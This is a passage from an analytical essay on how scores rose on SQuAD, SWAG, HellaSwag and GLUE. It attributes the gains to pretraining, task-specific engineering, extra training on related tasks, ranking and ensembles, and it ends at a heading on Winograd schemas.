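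GloVe can also be counted as pretraining. When Seo and colleagues removed the GloVe vectors from BiDAF, its F1 on development questions fell by 10.5 points, to 66.8. The drop probably overstates pretraining's contribution, because the network then had only the letters of each word and could not learn its own word vectors. Even with a drop that large, QANet would have scored about 74, and 55% of the gain would have come without any pretraining.

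These shares also depend on the order in which the systems appeared. A single BERT-Large reached an F1 of 90.9 on the development questions, using no data beyond its pretraining text and SQuAD's own examples and adding only two new vectors for the task. Had it appeared in the summer of 2016, it would have produced nearly the whole gain, and few people would have bothered to design BiDAF. Systems could reach the human score on SQuAD 1.1 without BERT, but that doesn't mean pretraining is worth only a point or two.

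### SQuAD 2.0: questions without answers

For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues gave crowdworkers whole articles from version 1.1 and asked them to write up to five questions per paragraph that the paragraph could not answer. Each question had to refer to something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, a paragraph about American conservation law mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, then names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty. A system that looks for the name of a law near the right words will answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act", when it should decline to answer.

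These questions were much harder than ones that a program can generate. The best system at release had an F1 of 67.6 on the development questions. The same design scored 89.6 when the researchers instead used unanswerable questions that a program had made by swapping in different names, numbers or opposites. About half of the systems' wrong answers to the workers' unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible answer that the worker had in mind. Of 100 supposedly unanswerable questions that the researchers checked, 7 did have an answer.

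On an unanswerable question, a system gets full marks for abstaining and zero for anything else. Since 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions are unanswerable, a program that always abstains scores 48.9. The best system at release had a test F1 of 66.3, closer to that score than to the human 89.5. It already used ELMo, so even the first top score came from a pretrained system. The same design without ELMo scored 62.3.

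| Date | System | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2018 | BiDAF + self-attention + ELMo, single model | 63.4 | 66.3 |
| 15 August 2018 | Reinforced Mnemonic Reader + Answer Verifier, single model | 71.8 | 74.3 |
| 13 September 2018 | nlnet, single model | 74.3 | 77.1 |
| 5 November 2018 | MIR-MRC (F-Net), single model | 74.8 | 78.0 |
| 8 November 2018 | BERT, single model | 80.0 | 83.1 |
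| 20 March 2019 | BERT + DAE + AoA, ensemble | 87.15 | 89.47 |
| 20 July 2019 | RoBERTa, single model | 86.82 | 89.80 |
| | Human score | 86.83 | 89.45 |

On 20 March 2019, a system from a joint laboratory of the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company iFLYTEK passed the human F1 by 0.02 points. The best F1 had risen by 23.2 points since the benchmark's release. Systems without BERT produced 11.7 of those points, about half. BERT itself added 5.1, and teams gained the remaining 6.4 by building on BERT over the next four months.

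### When to abstain

BERT's rule for abstaining treats "no answer" as a span that starts and ends at the marker that opens every input. With C as the marker's final vector, Tᵢ as that of token i, and S and E as the start and end vectors from fine-tuning, the two scores are

s(no answer) = S·C + E·C

s(i, j) = S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ

BERT finds the span with the highest s(i, j) and gives it as the answer only if

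s(i, j) > s(no answer) + τ.

The same threshold τ applies to every question. Suppose that for the treaty question, "Bald Eagle Protection Act" scores 5.4 and "no answer" scores 5.0. BERT gives the wrong answer with τ = 0 and abstains with τ = 1. But with τ = 1 it would also abstain when a correct answer scored only 0.4 above "no answer". Devlin and colleagues chose the τ that gave the highest F1 on the development questions.

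Rajpurkar and colleagues also tuned a threshold for their own systems and found that it worked slightly better than picking the most probable option. They suggested this may be partly because a third of the training questions have no answer, compared with about half of the development and test questions, so a model may learn to answer too readily.

Other teams added answer verifiers. Typically, one network proposes an answer, another checks whether the text supports it, and the system abstains if their combined uncertainty is too high. When the Reinforced Mnemonic Reader first appeared with a verifier in August 2018, it raised the best F1 from 70.9 to 74.3. Some of that gain was surely due to the reader, which was already among the best on SQuAD 1.1.

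Verifiers seem to have made little difference with stronger pretrained models. XLNet, a successor to BERT, first scored 89.1 as a single model, and two other teams that added a verifier to it also scored 89.1. RoBERTa scored 89.8 alone and 89.6 with a verifier. An ensemble of ALBERT, another successor, went from 92.2 to 92.4 with a verifier and one other addition. Different teams trained these systems, so the comparison is rough, but a large benefit should still be visible.

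Better pretraining helped more. In July 2019 a team from Facebook and the University of Washington entered four single models on SQuAD 2.0. The original BERT-Large scored 83.3. A version they pretrained again with better settings scored 85.9, and one pretrained on continuous passages instead of pairs of passages scored 86.6. SpanBERT, which is trained to predict whole missing phrases, scored 88.7, so changes to pretraining added 5.4 points in total. In the same week RoBERTa became the first single model on the leaderboard to pass the human F1, though it missed the human exact match score by 0.01. The task-specific additions and ensembles had already reached the human score in March.

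### What kind of steering raised the scores

All of these results required training on the task. SQuAD 1.1 has 87,599 training examples, whereas MCTest, an earlier set of reading questions written by people, has 2,640 questions in total. Seo and colleagues thought datasets like MCTest were too small to train networks such as theirs. But the logistic regression also trained on SQuAD's examples and scored only 51.0. Apart from additions like QANet's translated paragraphs, the labelled data stayed the same from 2016 to 2018, so task training can't explain why the later systems did so much better than the early ones.

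Most of the rise from 51.0 to the mid-80s came from architectures that researchers built for reading comprehension and tested mainly on SQuAD. This is close to test-specific engineering, but the designs also worked on other question-answering datasets. With small changes to its output layer and training, BiDAF achieved the best single-model results on two sets of questions about news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The later QANet scored an F1 of 56.6 on TriviaQA's Wikipedia questions, compared with 45.7 for BiDAF. Researchers had to retrain the networks on each new dataset, however, and a design that matches a question to a paragraph has no obvious use in judging whether a single sentence is grammatical.

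QANet's mixing ratio, BERT's threshold and the verifiers are narrower and better fit the definition of test-specific engineering. Their visible effects are mostly a point or two.

The attention and investment that SQuAD attracted probably mattered too. In *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab* (April 2017), Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang counted more than 17 teams from companies and universities that had submitted systems in the first ten months, and credited this activity with producing new architectures. Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, IBM, Salesforce and Facebook appear on the leaderboard. Some of these companies would have worked on question answering anyway, since search engines need it, but so many groups are unlikely to have refined the same kind of network so quickly without a shared dataset and a public ranking.

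BERT's last 1.5 points on SQuAD 1.1, and much of the later rise on SQuAD 2.0, came mainly from general pretraining. SQuAD may have influenced pretraining too, by helping researchers choose between methods. Peters and colleagues used development scores on SQuAD and two other tasks to compare versions of ELMo. On SQuAD, a weighted mix of all the language model's layers gave an F1 of 85.2, compared with 84.7 for the top layer alone, and the mix also scored higher on the other two tasks. They used the mix on every task in the paper.

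## SWAG: a test passed within months of its release

A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released SWAG in August 2018 with a best score of 59.2%, and in October BERT scored 86.3%. Researchers had about two months to build systems for SWAG before BERT appeared, compared with the more than two years they had spent on SQuAD 1.1.

Each SWAG question gives a caption from a film or a YouTube video, the first words of the next caption, and four possible endings. The task is to pick the most plausible ending. The right answer is the real caption's ending, and a computer program wrote the three wrong ones. In one example, a woman on stage takes a seat at the piano. The right answer is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", and one of the wrong answers is that she "sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll". About 73,000 of the 113,000 questions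 are for training, with 20,000 each for development and testing.

### How adversarial filtering works

If the wrong endings differ in style from the right ones, a system can score well without understanding the situation. *SWAG* describes a procedure meant to prevent this, called adversarial filtering.

A language model first writes 1,023 different endings for each caption, and nine of these become the provisional wrong answers. The filtering program then splits the questions at random, 80% to 20%, and trains a classifier on the larger part to tell real endings from generated ones. It tries out the classifier on the smaller part. If f(r) is the classifier's score for the real ending and f(w) its score for a wrong one, the wrong ending counts as easy when

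f(w) < f(r).

For each question, the program replaces two easy endings with others from the pool that have higher scores. Suppose the real piano ending scores 0.6 and the doll ending scores 0.2. The program might replace the doll ending with one that scores 0.7, which the classifier would wrongly prefer to the real one. The program then makes a new random split, retrains the classifier and repeats the process until accuracy stops falling. For SWAG, accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly 25%, the score expected from guessing.

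The classifier combined four small models that used only stylistic features, such as an ending's length, its vocabulary and the order of its most common words. An absurd ending could therefore pass the classifier if it was written like a real caption.

Paid workers then compared each real ending with five of the surviving fakes. The team kept the real ending as the right answer if a worker ranked it first or second, which happened 74% of the time. They threw out any fake that the worker ranked first or called gibberish.

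SWAG's creators warned that subtle clues probably remained in the dataset. One of their models, which used ELMo, scored about 43% when it saw only the endings.

### The scores

| System or people | Accuracy on SWAG |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 |
| ESIM with fixed word vectors | 52.7 |
| ESIM with ELMo | 59.2 |
| GPT | 78.0 |
| BERT-Large | 86.3 |
| One crowdworker | 82.8 |
| One expert | 85.0 |
| Five crowdworkers, majority vote | 88.0 |

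ESIM is a network designed to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The expert was the SWAG paper's first author.

The human scores come from only 100 questions. For a score of 85%, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/100), or about 3.6 points, so the expert's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 92%. BERT's score comes from 20,000 questions and has a standard error of about 0.2 points. Its 1.3-point lead over the expert and its 1.7-point deficit against the five workers are both small relative to the uncertainty in the human scores. BERT was roughly as accurate as people on this test, but 100 questions are too few for a finer comparison. RoBERTa passed the five workers in July 2019 with 89.9, according to Papers With Code 2's *Common Sense Reasoning on SWAG*.

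### What the timing shows

OpenAI announced GPT in *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning* on 11 June 2018, two months before SWAG came out, so SWAG can't have influenced GPT's design, its pretraining or OpenAI's decision to build it. Devlin and colleagues reported a GPT score 18.8 points above the best system from SWAG's creators, which is 69% of BERT-Large's 27.1-point gain over that system. This is the clearest evidence in this episode that a general method can raise a benchmark score even when nobody designed it for that benchmark.

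It is less clear that BERT was designed without SWAG in mind. Pretraining took only four days, so Google's team had time to react to SWAG before publishing in October. BERT's next sentence prediction exercise also resembles a SWAG question. But Devlin and colleagues give a different reason for including it, and GPT scored 78.0 without one. Cade Metz of the *New York Times* was probably right when he wrote, in *Finally, A Machine That Can Finish Your Sentence* (2018), that BERT "was not even designed to take the test".

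SWAG came out too late to influence GPT, but older benchmarks like it could have. OpenAI had already tested GPT on ROCStories, which asks a system to choose the more sensible ending for a short story, and on COPA, which asks for the likely cause or result of an event. It singled out its results on these tests as particularly exciting. If OpenAI's researchers used such scores to choose between versions of GPT, benchmarks for common sense could have helped shape a model that later did well on SWAG.

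### What the models learned from SWAG's training questions

Researchers fine-tuned both GPT and BERT on SWAG's training questions. The same program produced the wrong endings in the training and test questions, so the models could have learned patterns in its output.

In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) measured how BERT's accuracy on SWAG depended on the number of training questions. With only 64, BERT did better than ESIM with ELMo trained on the full set, but it needed more than 16,000 to get close to human accuracy. Pretraining let BERT learn the task from far fewer examples, but its near-human score still required a lot of training on the task.

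They also removed parts of the questions, in both training and testing, to find out what BERT was learning. Its accuracy was 86.7% on intact development questions and 74.8% when it saw only the four endings. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it still scored 60.4%, slightly more than ESIM with ELMo had scored on intact questions.

Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, ran a similar check and got 70.0% from the endings alone, against 80.9% with the context. The share of BERT's advantage over guessing that remains without the context is

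(74.8 − 25) / (86.7 − 25) ≈ 81%

in the HellaSwag experiment, and also about 81% in this one. That probably overstates the importance of stylistic clues. Some wrong endings make no sense in any context, and it takes some knowledge of the world to notice. Trichelair and colleagues also point out that the context added almost 11 points, which they take as a sign of some understanding of the situation.

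The filter had missed these clues because its classifiers were too weak to find them. Zellers and colleagues reran the filtering with BERT-Large as the classifier. BERT's accuracy never fell below roughly 75% on endings from SWAG's original language model, an LSTM, however many endings the program replaced, but it fell below 30% on endings from GPT. The LSTM's endings were apparently so different from human writing that almost none of them could fool BERT.

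The filter may also explain part of the 27-point jump. It removed the endings that small, older networks could easily classify, which lowered the scores of systems built from similar parts, such as ESIM with ELMo. A new kind of model would have had an advantage on SWAG even if it had no more common sense than those systems.

The argument from timing still holds. ESIM with ELMo was trained on the same questions as GPT and scored much lower, so task training alone can't explain the difference. A general method raised the score on a test that its developers had never seen, but partly by learning the test's quirks faster than older methods could. The higher SWAG scores are therefore much weaker evidence that models gained common sense. BERT had passed the Allen Institute's own test, but Oren Etzioni, who ran the institute, told Metz that machines were still a long way from human common sense.

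### HellaSwag: the same test with a stronger filter

In May 2019, Zellers and colleagues released HellaSwag, which keeps SWAG's format but uses GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT-Large to filter them. It has 70,000 questions. Some come from video captions, as in SWAG. The rest come from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, and have endings about two sentences long. One wrong ending is advice to drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. Half of the test questions are about activities that aren't in the training set, such as sharpening knives.

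The scores below come from the leaderboard that Zellers and colleagues maintained.

| Date | System | All questions | Activities in the training set | New activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | ESIM with ELMo | 33.3 | 34.2 | 32.3 |
| May 2019 | GPT | 41.7 | 44.0 | 39.3 |
| May 2019 | BERT-Large | 47.3 | 49.7 | 45.0 |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | 85.2 | 87.3 | 83.1 |
| March 2020 | ALUM | 85.6 | 86.5 | 84.6 |
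| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 95.3 | 94.8 | 95.7 |
| | Five crowdworkers, majority vote | 95.6 | 95.6 | 95.7 |

BERT roughly matched human accuracy on SWAG but fell 48 points short of it on HellaSwag, which people found even easier. A BERT fine-tuned on SWAG and then tested on HellaSwag scored only 34.6% overall and 28% on the WikiHow questions, barely better than guessing. Zellers and colleagues concluded that models like BERT are "rapid surface learners" that pick up the patterns of a particular dataset, and that nobody had yet solved the underlying task.

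The transfer result is good evidence for this. The 47.3% is weaker evidence, because BERT had been used to filter out the questions it found easy. Zellers and colleagues reply that every other model they tried did even worse. They also tested a model stronger than the filter, using BERT-Base to filter WikiHow questions and then testing BERT-Large on them. BERT-Large scored 63%, well above its result on the real benchmark but still far below human scores.

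The HellaSwag paper also estimated how much computing it would take to reach the human score by pretraining alone. Extending the trend of the models tested gave a billion hours on one graphics processor, or more than 100,000 years, unless methods improved. Two months later RoBERTa scored 85.2%, closing most of the gap on a test built to defeat BERT. RoBERTa has the same basic architecture as BERT-Large, and the gain came from pretraining it for longer and on more text, then fine-tuning it on HellaSwag's own examples.

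Models took longer to gain the remaining 10 points. OpenCodePapers' *sentence completion on hellaswag* lists a version of DeBERTa, another successor to BERT, at 93.0 in June 2020 and Unicorn, an 11-billion-parameter model, at 93.9 in March 2021. GPT-4 came within 0.3 points of the human score in March 2023, almost four years after the benchmark's release. The human score comes from about 400 questions and has a standard error of around one point, so the two scores are effectively equal.

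GPT-4's result also partly answers the objection about fine-tuning, because OpenAI tested the base model with ten solved examples in its prompt and did not fine-tune it on HellaSwag. BERT and RoBERTa each did more than 4 points worse on new activities than on those in the training set, but GPT-4 did slightly better on the new ones, as we would expect from a model not fitted to that set. However, WikiHow's articles are public, so GPT-4 may have had the advantage of seeing some of the real endings in pretraining. It scored 98.0 on the WikiHow questions, above the human 96.5, but 90.1 on the video captions, where people scored 94.0.

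HellaSwag's endings also give away answers, even to models without fine-tuning. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) removed the context from its development questions or replaced it with filler text, and about 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, answered about 87% of the full questions correctly and still got 65% right with no context. The researchers attribute this to flaws in the benchmark rather than memorised answers. Another language model reviewed the questions for them and found very implausible wording in the wrong endings of 85% of them, including advice to improve a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" covers. In 2019, BERT often could not tell the wrong endings GPT had written from the real ones, but later models often could, even without the context.

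## GLUE: from launch past the human baseline in little over a year

GLUE went online in April 2018 with a best score of about 70, and by early July 2019 systems had passed the human score of 87.1. Much of the rise came from a few tasks with little training data.

### Nine tasks and one score

The tasks draw on very different kinds of text, and their training sets range from 634 examples to 393,000.

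| Task | What the system judges | Source of the text | Training examples | Test examples | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | Linguistics books and articles | 8,500 | 1,000 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | Whether a review is favourable | Film reviews | 67,000 | 1,800 | Accuracy |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences mean the same | Online news | 3,500 | 1,700 | Accuracy, F1 |
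| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | Quora | 364,000 | 391,000 | Accuracy, F1 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | Headlines, captions and others | 5,700 | 1,400 | Two correlations |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | Speech, fiction, government reports and others | 393,000 | 20,000 | Accuracy on two test sets |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | Wikipedia | 108,000 | 5,700 | Accuracy |
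| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | Online news | 2,500 | 3,000 | Accuracy |
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | Fiction | 634 | 146 | Accuracy |

The overall score is a macro-average, in which every task counts equally however many examples it has. Wang and colleagues first average the metrics within each task and then average the nine results. On MRPC, for example, BERT's accuracy of 85.4 and F1 of 89.3 average to 87.35. Its nine results add up to 724.7, for an overall score of 80.5.

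CoLA needs a different metric because its two labels are unevenly split, so a program could get a high accuracy by accepting every sentence. The Matthews correlation is

M = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

where TP is the number of grammatical sentences the system accepts, TN the ungrammatical ones it rejects, FP the ungrammatical ones it accepts and FN the grammatical ones it rejects. Suppose 700 of 1,000 sentences are grammatical, and a system accepts 630 of these and rejects 150 of the other 300. Its accuracy is 78%, but M is 84,000/189,800, or about 0.44, which GLUE reports as 44. A program that accepts everything has an accuracy of 70% and a Matthews correlation of zero.

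### Why GLUE includes small training sets

Wang and colleagues built GLUE to encourage systems whose knowledge of language carries over from one task to another. An earlier collection, SentEval, tested only models that turn each sentence into a single vector, which rules out comparing two sentences word by word. GLUE accepts any system that can process single sentences and pairs of sentences. It allows a separate model for each task, but Wang and colleagues wrote that it "incentivizes sharing knowledge across tasks because certain tasks have very limited training data".

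To do well on RTE, for example, a system needs knowledge from outside the task's own training examples. A network trained on those examples alone scored 48.3%, no better than guessing, while a similar network trained on all nine tasks together reached 61.1%.

The macro-average strengthens this incentive. Five of the nine tasks have fewer than 10,000 training examples, and together they account for about 2% of GLUE's labelled examples but 56% of the score.

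At first the incentive had little effect. Joint training helped on some small tasks, but the builders' separate models still outperformed their shared ones overall. GPT and BERT then drew knowledge from unlabelled text, and their developers fine-tuned a separate copy for each task. This satisfied the incentive just as well, because GLUE scores do not depend on where a model's knowledge comes from.

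### From 70 to 88.5

Several teams improved on BERT. *Sentence Encoders on STILTs* (Phang, Févry and Bowman, 2018) added a round of training on one large labelled task before the final fine-tuning. *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (Xiaodong Liu, He and colleagues at Microsoft, 2019) trained BERT on all nine GLUE tasks together and called the result MT-DNN. *XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) replaced BERT's pretraining exercise with a new one.

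| Date | System | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Best baseline at launch | About 70 |
| June 2018 | GPT | 72.8 |
| October 2018 | BERT-Large | 80.5 |
| February 2019 | BERT on STILTs | 81.8 |
| February 2019 | MT-DNN | 82.7 |
| April 2019 | MT-DNN with distillation | 83.7 |
| May 2019 | BigBird, a later MT-DNN | 83.9 |
| July 2019 | MT-DNN, ensemble | 87.6 |
| July 2019 | XLNet, ensemble | 88.4 |
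| July 2019 | RoBERTa, ensemble | 88.5 |
| | Human score | 87.1 |

Published figures for the same system sometimes differ. Nangia and Bowman put the launch score at 70.0, while the February 2019 leaderboard listed an early baseline at 70.5. The April 2018 version of the GLUE paper reports an average of 60.3 for its best system, but that system's nine results average 67.0. Nearly every average in the table equals the sum of the nine results divided by ten, so the 60.3 looks like an arithmetic error.

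GPT's GLUE score of 72.8 includes 53.4 on WNLI. Phang and colleagues list GPT at 74.1 because they credit it with 65.1 on that task, the score for always giving the most common answer. BERT's score was 80.4 in the October 2018 paper and 80.5 later. GLUE's maintainers revised QNLI in January 2019, and BERT's result on that task rose from 91.1 to 92.7, enough to explain the difference. In October 2018, Devlin and colleagues also reported an average without WNLI, which was 81.9.

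### The human score

Nangia and Bowman published the human score in May 2019, when the best system already scored 83.9. For each task, their crowdworkers did 20 practice examples, with the option to reveal the correct answers, and needed to get 65% right to continue. Nangia and Bowman set this threshold low because the website couldn't stop workers from changing an answer after seeing the correct one. They calculated the human score from 500 test examples per task (145 for WNLI). On STS-B, they averaged the five workers' ratings instead of taking a majority vote.

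People with more expertise would probably have scored higher. On CoLA, the crowdworkers scored 66.4, while five linguistics PhD students in an earlier study scored 71.3 on 200 sentences. The sample size also adds some uncertainty. A score of 90% on 500 examples has a standard error of about 1.3 points, though such errors partly cancel out when averaged over nine tasks. RoBERTa's 1.4-point lead is therefore probably real, but only as a lead over briefly trained crowdworkers.

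The workers outscored BERT on six of the nine tasks. BERT's largest lead was on QQP, with an F1 of 72.1 against the workers' 59.5, probably because it had learned how the dataset labels its pairs from the large training set. To test this explanation, Nangia and Bowman looked only at examples on which all five workers agreed, since these should include fewer unclear cases. BERT's lead on QQP shrank from 12.6 points to 3.9, and on MRPC the workers moved slightly ahead. This test is suggestive but not conclusive, because choosing examples on which people agree favours people.

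Nangia and Bowman's results for BERT with fewer training examples are better evidence:

| Training examples per task | GLUE score | QQP (F1) | MRPC (F1) | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80.5 | 72.1 | 89.3 | 86.7 | 92.7 |
| At most 5,000 | 75.8 | 61.0 | 89.3 | 76.4 | 89.2 |
| At most 1,000 | 70.7 | 55.8 | 84.3 | 66.5 | 86.6 |
| At most 500 | 68.5 | 51.2 | 80.7 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Human score | 87.1 | 59.5 | 86.3 | 92.0 | 91.2 |

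With 5,000 training examples, BERT's lead on QQP falls to 1.5 points, and with 1,000 it is behind, so its advantage there came from task training. BERT's performance on QNLI falls much less, perhaps because QNLI's sentences come from Wikipedia, which was also part of BERT's pretraining text.

### Longer training, more text and a new objective

BERT's successors changed several things at once, which made it hard to tell why they scored higher. In the RoBERTa paper, Liu and colleagues kept BERT-Large's architecture and its masked-word prediction task but changed how they trained the model. The scores below are accuracy on development examples, and the number of sequences is the batch size times the number of training steps.

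| Model | Pretraining text | Sequences processed | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 16 GB | 256 million | 86.6 | 93.7 |
| RoBERTa, same text | 16 GB | 800 million | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| With more text | 160 GB | 800 million | 89.3 | 95.6 |
| With longer training | 160 GB | 2.4 billion | 90.0 | 96.1 |
| With still longer training | 160 GB | 4 billion | 90.2 | 96.4 |

Two-thirds of the gain on MNLI came before any new text was added. This part of the gain followed several changes made together, including the removal of next sentence prediction, and training also used three times as many sequences as BERT's. Using ten times as much text then added 0.3 points, and training for five times as long added another 0.9. Liu and colleagues concluded that BERT had been "significantly undertrained".

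Some of RoBERTa's other changes hardly mattered. Google's team had prepared ten copies of each training sequence, each with different words hidden, so over 40 passes BERT processed each copy four times. RoBERTa's program hides new words every time a sequence is used. In a test on a BERT-Base model, this change lowered accuracy on MNLI by 0.3 points and raised it on SST-2 by 0.4.

XLNet tests a different idea. When BERT has to predict two hidden words, it predicts each without using the other. If "New" and "York" are hidden in "New York is a city", BERT's training maximises

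log p(New | is a city) + log p(York | is a city).

XLNet needs no blanks. The training program picks a random order for the positions in a text, and the network predicts words using only those earlier in that order. If the order is "is", "a", "city", "New", "York", training maximises

log p(New | is a city) + log p(York | New, is a city).

The words stay in their normal places, so the network still learns English word order. Because the prediction order varies, the network also learns to use context on both sides of a word.

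When Yang and colleagues trained XLNet on BERT's text with nearly the same settings, it beat the best of three BERT versions by an average of 1.7 points over eight GLUE tasks. But when they later compared XLNet with RoBERTa, using a similar amount of text and RoBERTa's settings, XLNet led by an average of only 0.2 points. XLNet's new training objective apparently helped less once BERT's method had enough training.

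Benchmarks did influence these general methods, because researchers used scores to help select them. Liu and colleagues compared training settings for RoBERTa by their scores on SQuAD, MNLI, SST-2 and RACE, a set of reading questions from Chinese school exams. Yang and colleagues used the same four datasets to choose between versions of XLNet, and both teams dropped next sentence prediction after such comparisons. The teams did not make every choice by score, however. The RoBERTa team adopted a vocabulary that can represent any text, even though it did slightly worse on some tasks.

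The teams could have made some of these choices without benchmarks. Devlin and colleagues found that larger versions of BERT were both better at predicting hidden words in new text and more accurate on GLUE, so they could have chosen the larger model by its predictions alone. Prediction is less useful for choosing between BERT's training task and XLNet's, because the two predict words from different information. Researchers need a common test of what the models learned to make that choice.

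### Training on related tasks: RTE from 56% to 86.3%

On RTE, GPT scored 56.0%, BERT-Large scored 70.1% and the XLNet ensemble reached 86.3% in July 2019, compared with 93.6% for people. The first 14 points of improvement came from BERT's general changes, mainly reading in both directions, training on more text and using a larger network. Task-specific training could account for much of the later gain.

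RTE and MNLI both test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, but MNLI has more than 150 times as many training examples. People do about equally well on both, while BERT scored 16 points lower on RTE, probably because it had too few training examples. Devlin and colleagues had already noticed that training on MNLI helped with RTE, but they left such results out of their paper.

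Phang and colleagues tested this in three steps. They took a pretrained model, fine-tuned it on MNLI and then fine-tuned it again on RTE. This raised BERT's test score from 70.1% to 80.1%. The choice of the middle task mattered a great deal, as BERT's results on RTE's development examples show:

| Task before RTE | Accuracy on RTE |
|---|---|
| None | 70.0 |
| MNLI | 83.4 |
| SNLI, another entailment dataset | 80.1 |
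| QQP | 74.7 |
| Detecting sentences with swapped words | 59.6 |

Extra training was not enough by itself, since the swapped-word exercise made BERT worse. The same exercise raised GPT's accuracy from 58.1% to 66.1%. Phang and colleagues suggest that the results differed because GPT had not been trained on classification before fine-tuning, while BERT had, through next sentence prediction. If so, next sentence prediction may have had some use after all, though RoBERTa did very well without it.

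Liu and colleagues at Microsoft trained MT-DNN on the nine tasks mixed together rather than in sequence. The model has one shared network, which starts as BERT-Large, and a separate output layer for each task. Each training step uses a small batch from one task and updates the shared network and that task's output layer. MT-DNN scored 79.1% on RTE after this joint training and 81.4% after further fine-tuning on RTE alone.

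Most of the improvement from both methods came from RTE. Intermediate training raised BERT's GLUE score by 1.4 points, and RTE's ten-point gain, averaged over GLUE's nine tasks, accounts for 1.1 of them. MT-DNN's gain was 2.2 points, of which RTE contributed 1.3. On MNLI, which already had plenty of examples, MT-DNN improved by less than 0.1 points. Intermediate training also did little or nothing for the two single-sentence tasks, CoLA and SST-2.

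MT-DNN's joint training also helped outside GLUE. On SciTail, a dataset of entailment questions from science, a smaller MT-DNN scored 81.9% after training on 23 examples, compared with 51.2% for BERT. With all 23,596 examples, MT-DNN scored 95.7% and BERT 94.3%. But GLUE also includes tasks that involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, so this is evidence of transfer within a type of task.

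Better pretraining reduced the need for help from MNLI:

| Model | RTE without MNLI | RTE with MNLI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 56.0 | 69.1 | 13.1 |
| BERT-Large | 70.1 | 80.1 | 10.0 |
| RoBERTa | 86.6 | 88.2 | 1.6 |

The RoBERTa row is only a rough comparison, because its first score comes from a single model on fewer than 300 development examples, with a standard error of about 2 points, and its second comes from an ensemble on the test set. Still, GPT with MNLI did about as well as BERT without it, and RoBERTa without MNLI did better than BERT with it. Labelled examples from a related task and better pretraining could partly substitute for each other, so there is no single correct way to divide RTE's 30-point gain between them.

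### Ranking, ensembles and distillation

QNLI asks whether a given sentence answers a question, and a system is supposed to judge each pair by itself. Liu and colleagues at Microsoft instead grouped the sentences that went with the same question and had the model pick the best one. If r(Q, A) is the model's score for sentence A and question Q, the probability of the correct sentence A⁺ is

P(A⁺ | Q) = exp r(Q, A⁺) / Σ exp r(Q, A)

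where the sum covers all the sentences in the group. Suppose the correct sentence scores 1.2 and a wrong one 0.7. A classifier that says "yes" to any score above zero would accept both and make a mistake. The ranking method gives them probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38 and picks the correct one.

On development examples from the original QNLI, ranking the candidate sentences raised accuracy from 90.5% to 96.1% with the same pretrained BERT, a gain that would add 0.6 points to the GLUE average. After the January 2019 revision of QNLI, teams found competing sentences in the training set and continued to rank them. The RoBERTa team did the same for its leaderboard entry, although it acknowledged that ranking "significantly simplifies the task" and reported ordinary classification results separately. Ranking is clearly test-specific engineering, because it relies on one sentence in each group being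 correct, information that a system judging a single pair would not have.

Distillation, in which a model learns from the predictions of other trained models as well as from the labels, added about a point to MT-DNN's GLUE score. *Improving Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks via Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Understanding* (2019), by the same four Microsoft researchers, reports a score of 83.7, up from 82.7, with the same architecture, starting weights and datasets.

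The effect of ensembles is harder to measure because none of these papers compares an ensemble with a single model on the GLUE test set. Microsoft's score rose from 83.9 in May to 87.6 in July, when its entry was an ensemble. A better WNLI result accounted for 2.7 of those 3.7 points, so ensembling and all other changes together added about one point.

RoBERTa's entry was also an ensemble, with five to seven models per task. Its eight-point lead over BERT on the leaderboard divides roughly as follows:

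| Source of the gain | Points on the GLUE average |
|---|---|
| General pretraining | 4.3 |
| Special treatment of WNLI | 2.7 |
| Ranking on QNLI | 0.5 |
| Ensembles, starting from MNLI on three tasks, and other differences | 0.5 |

The first figure comes from the development set, where a single RoBERTa model fine-tuned on each task's own data beat BERT by a total of 39 points over eight tasks. Dividing that total by nine gives about 4.3. The QNLI figure compares RoBERTa's classification score on the development set with its ranking score on the test set, so it may include some benefit from ensembling.

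General pretraining thus produced a little over half of RoBERTa's gain over BERT, and about four-fifths of the gain on tasks other than WNLI. Earlier, from October 2018 to April 2019, the best score had risen from 80.5 to 83.7 with BERT's original pretraining unchanged. Nearly all of that gain, by contrast, came from better use of GLUE's own labelled examples.

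## WNLI: the GLUE task that pretraining alone did not improve

WNLI is the smallest of GLUE's nine tasks. For the benchmark's first year, no system did better on it than a program that gives the same answer every time. Between May and July 2019, the best score rose from 65.1% to 90.4% after researchers changed how they presented the task to their models.

### Winograd schemas

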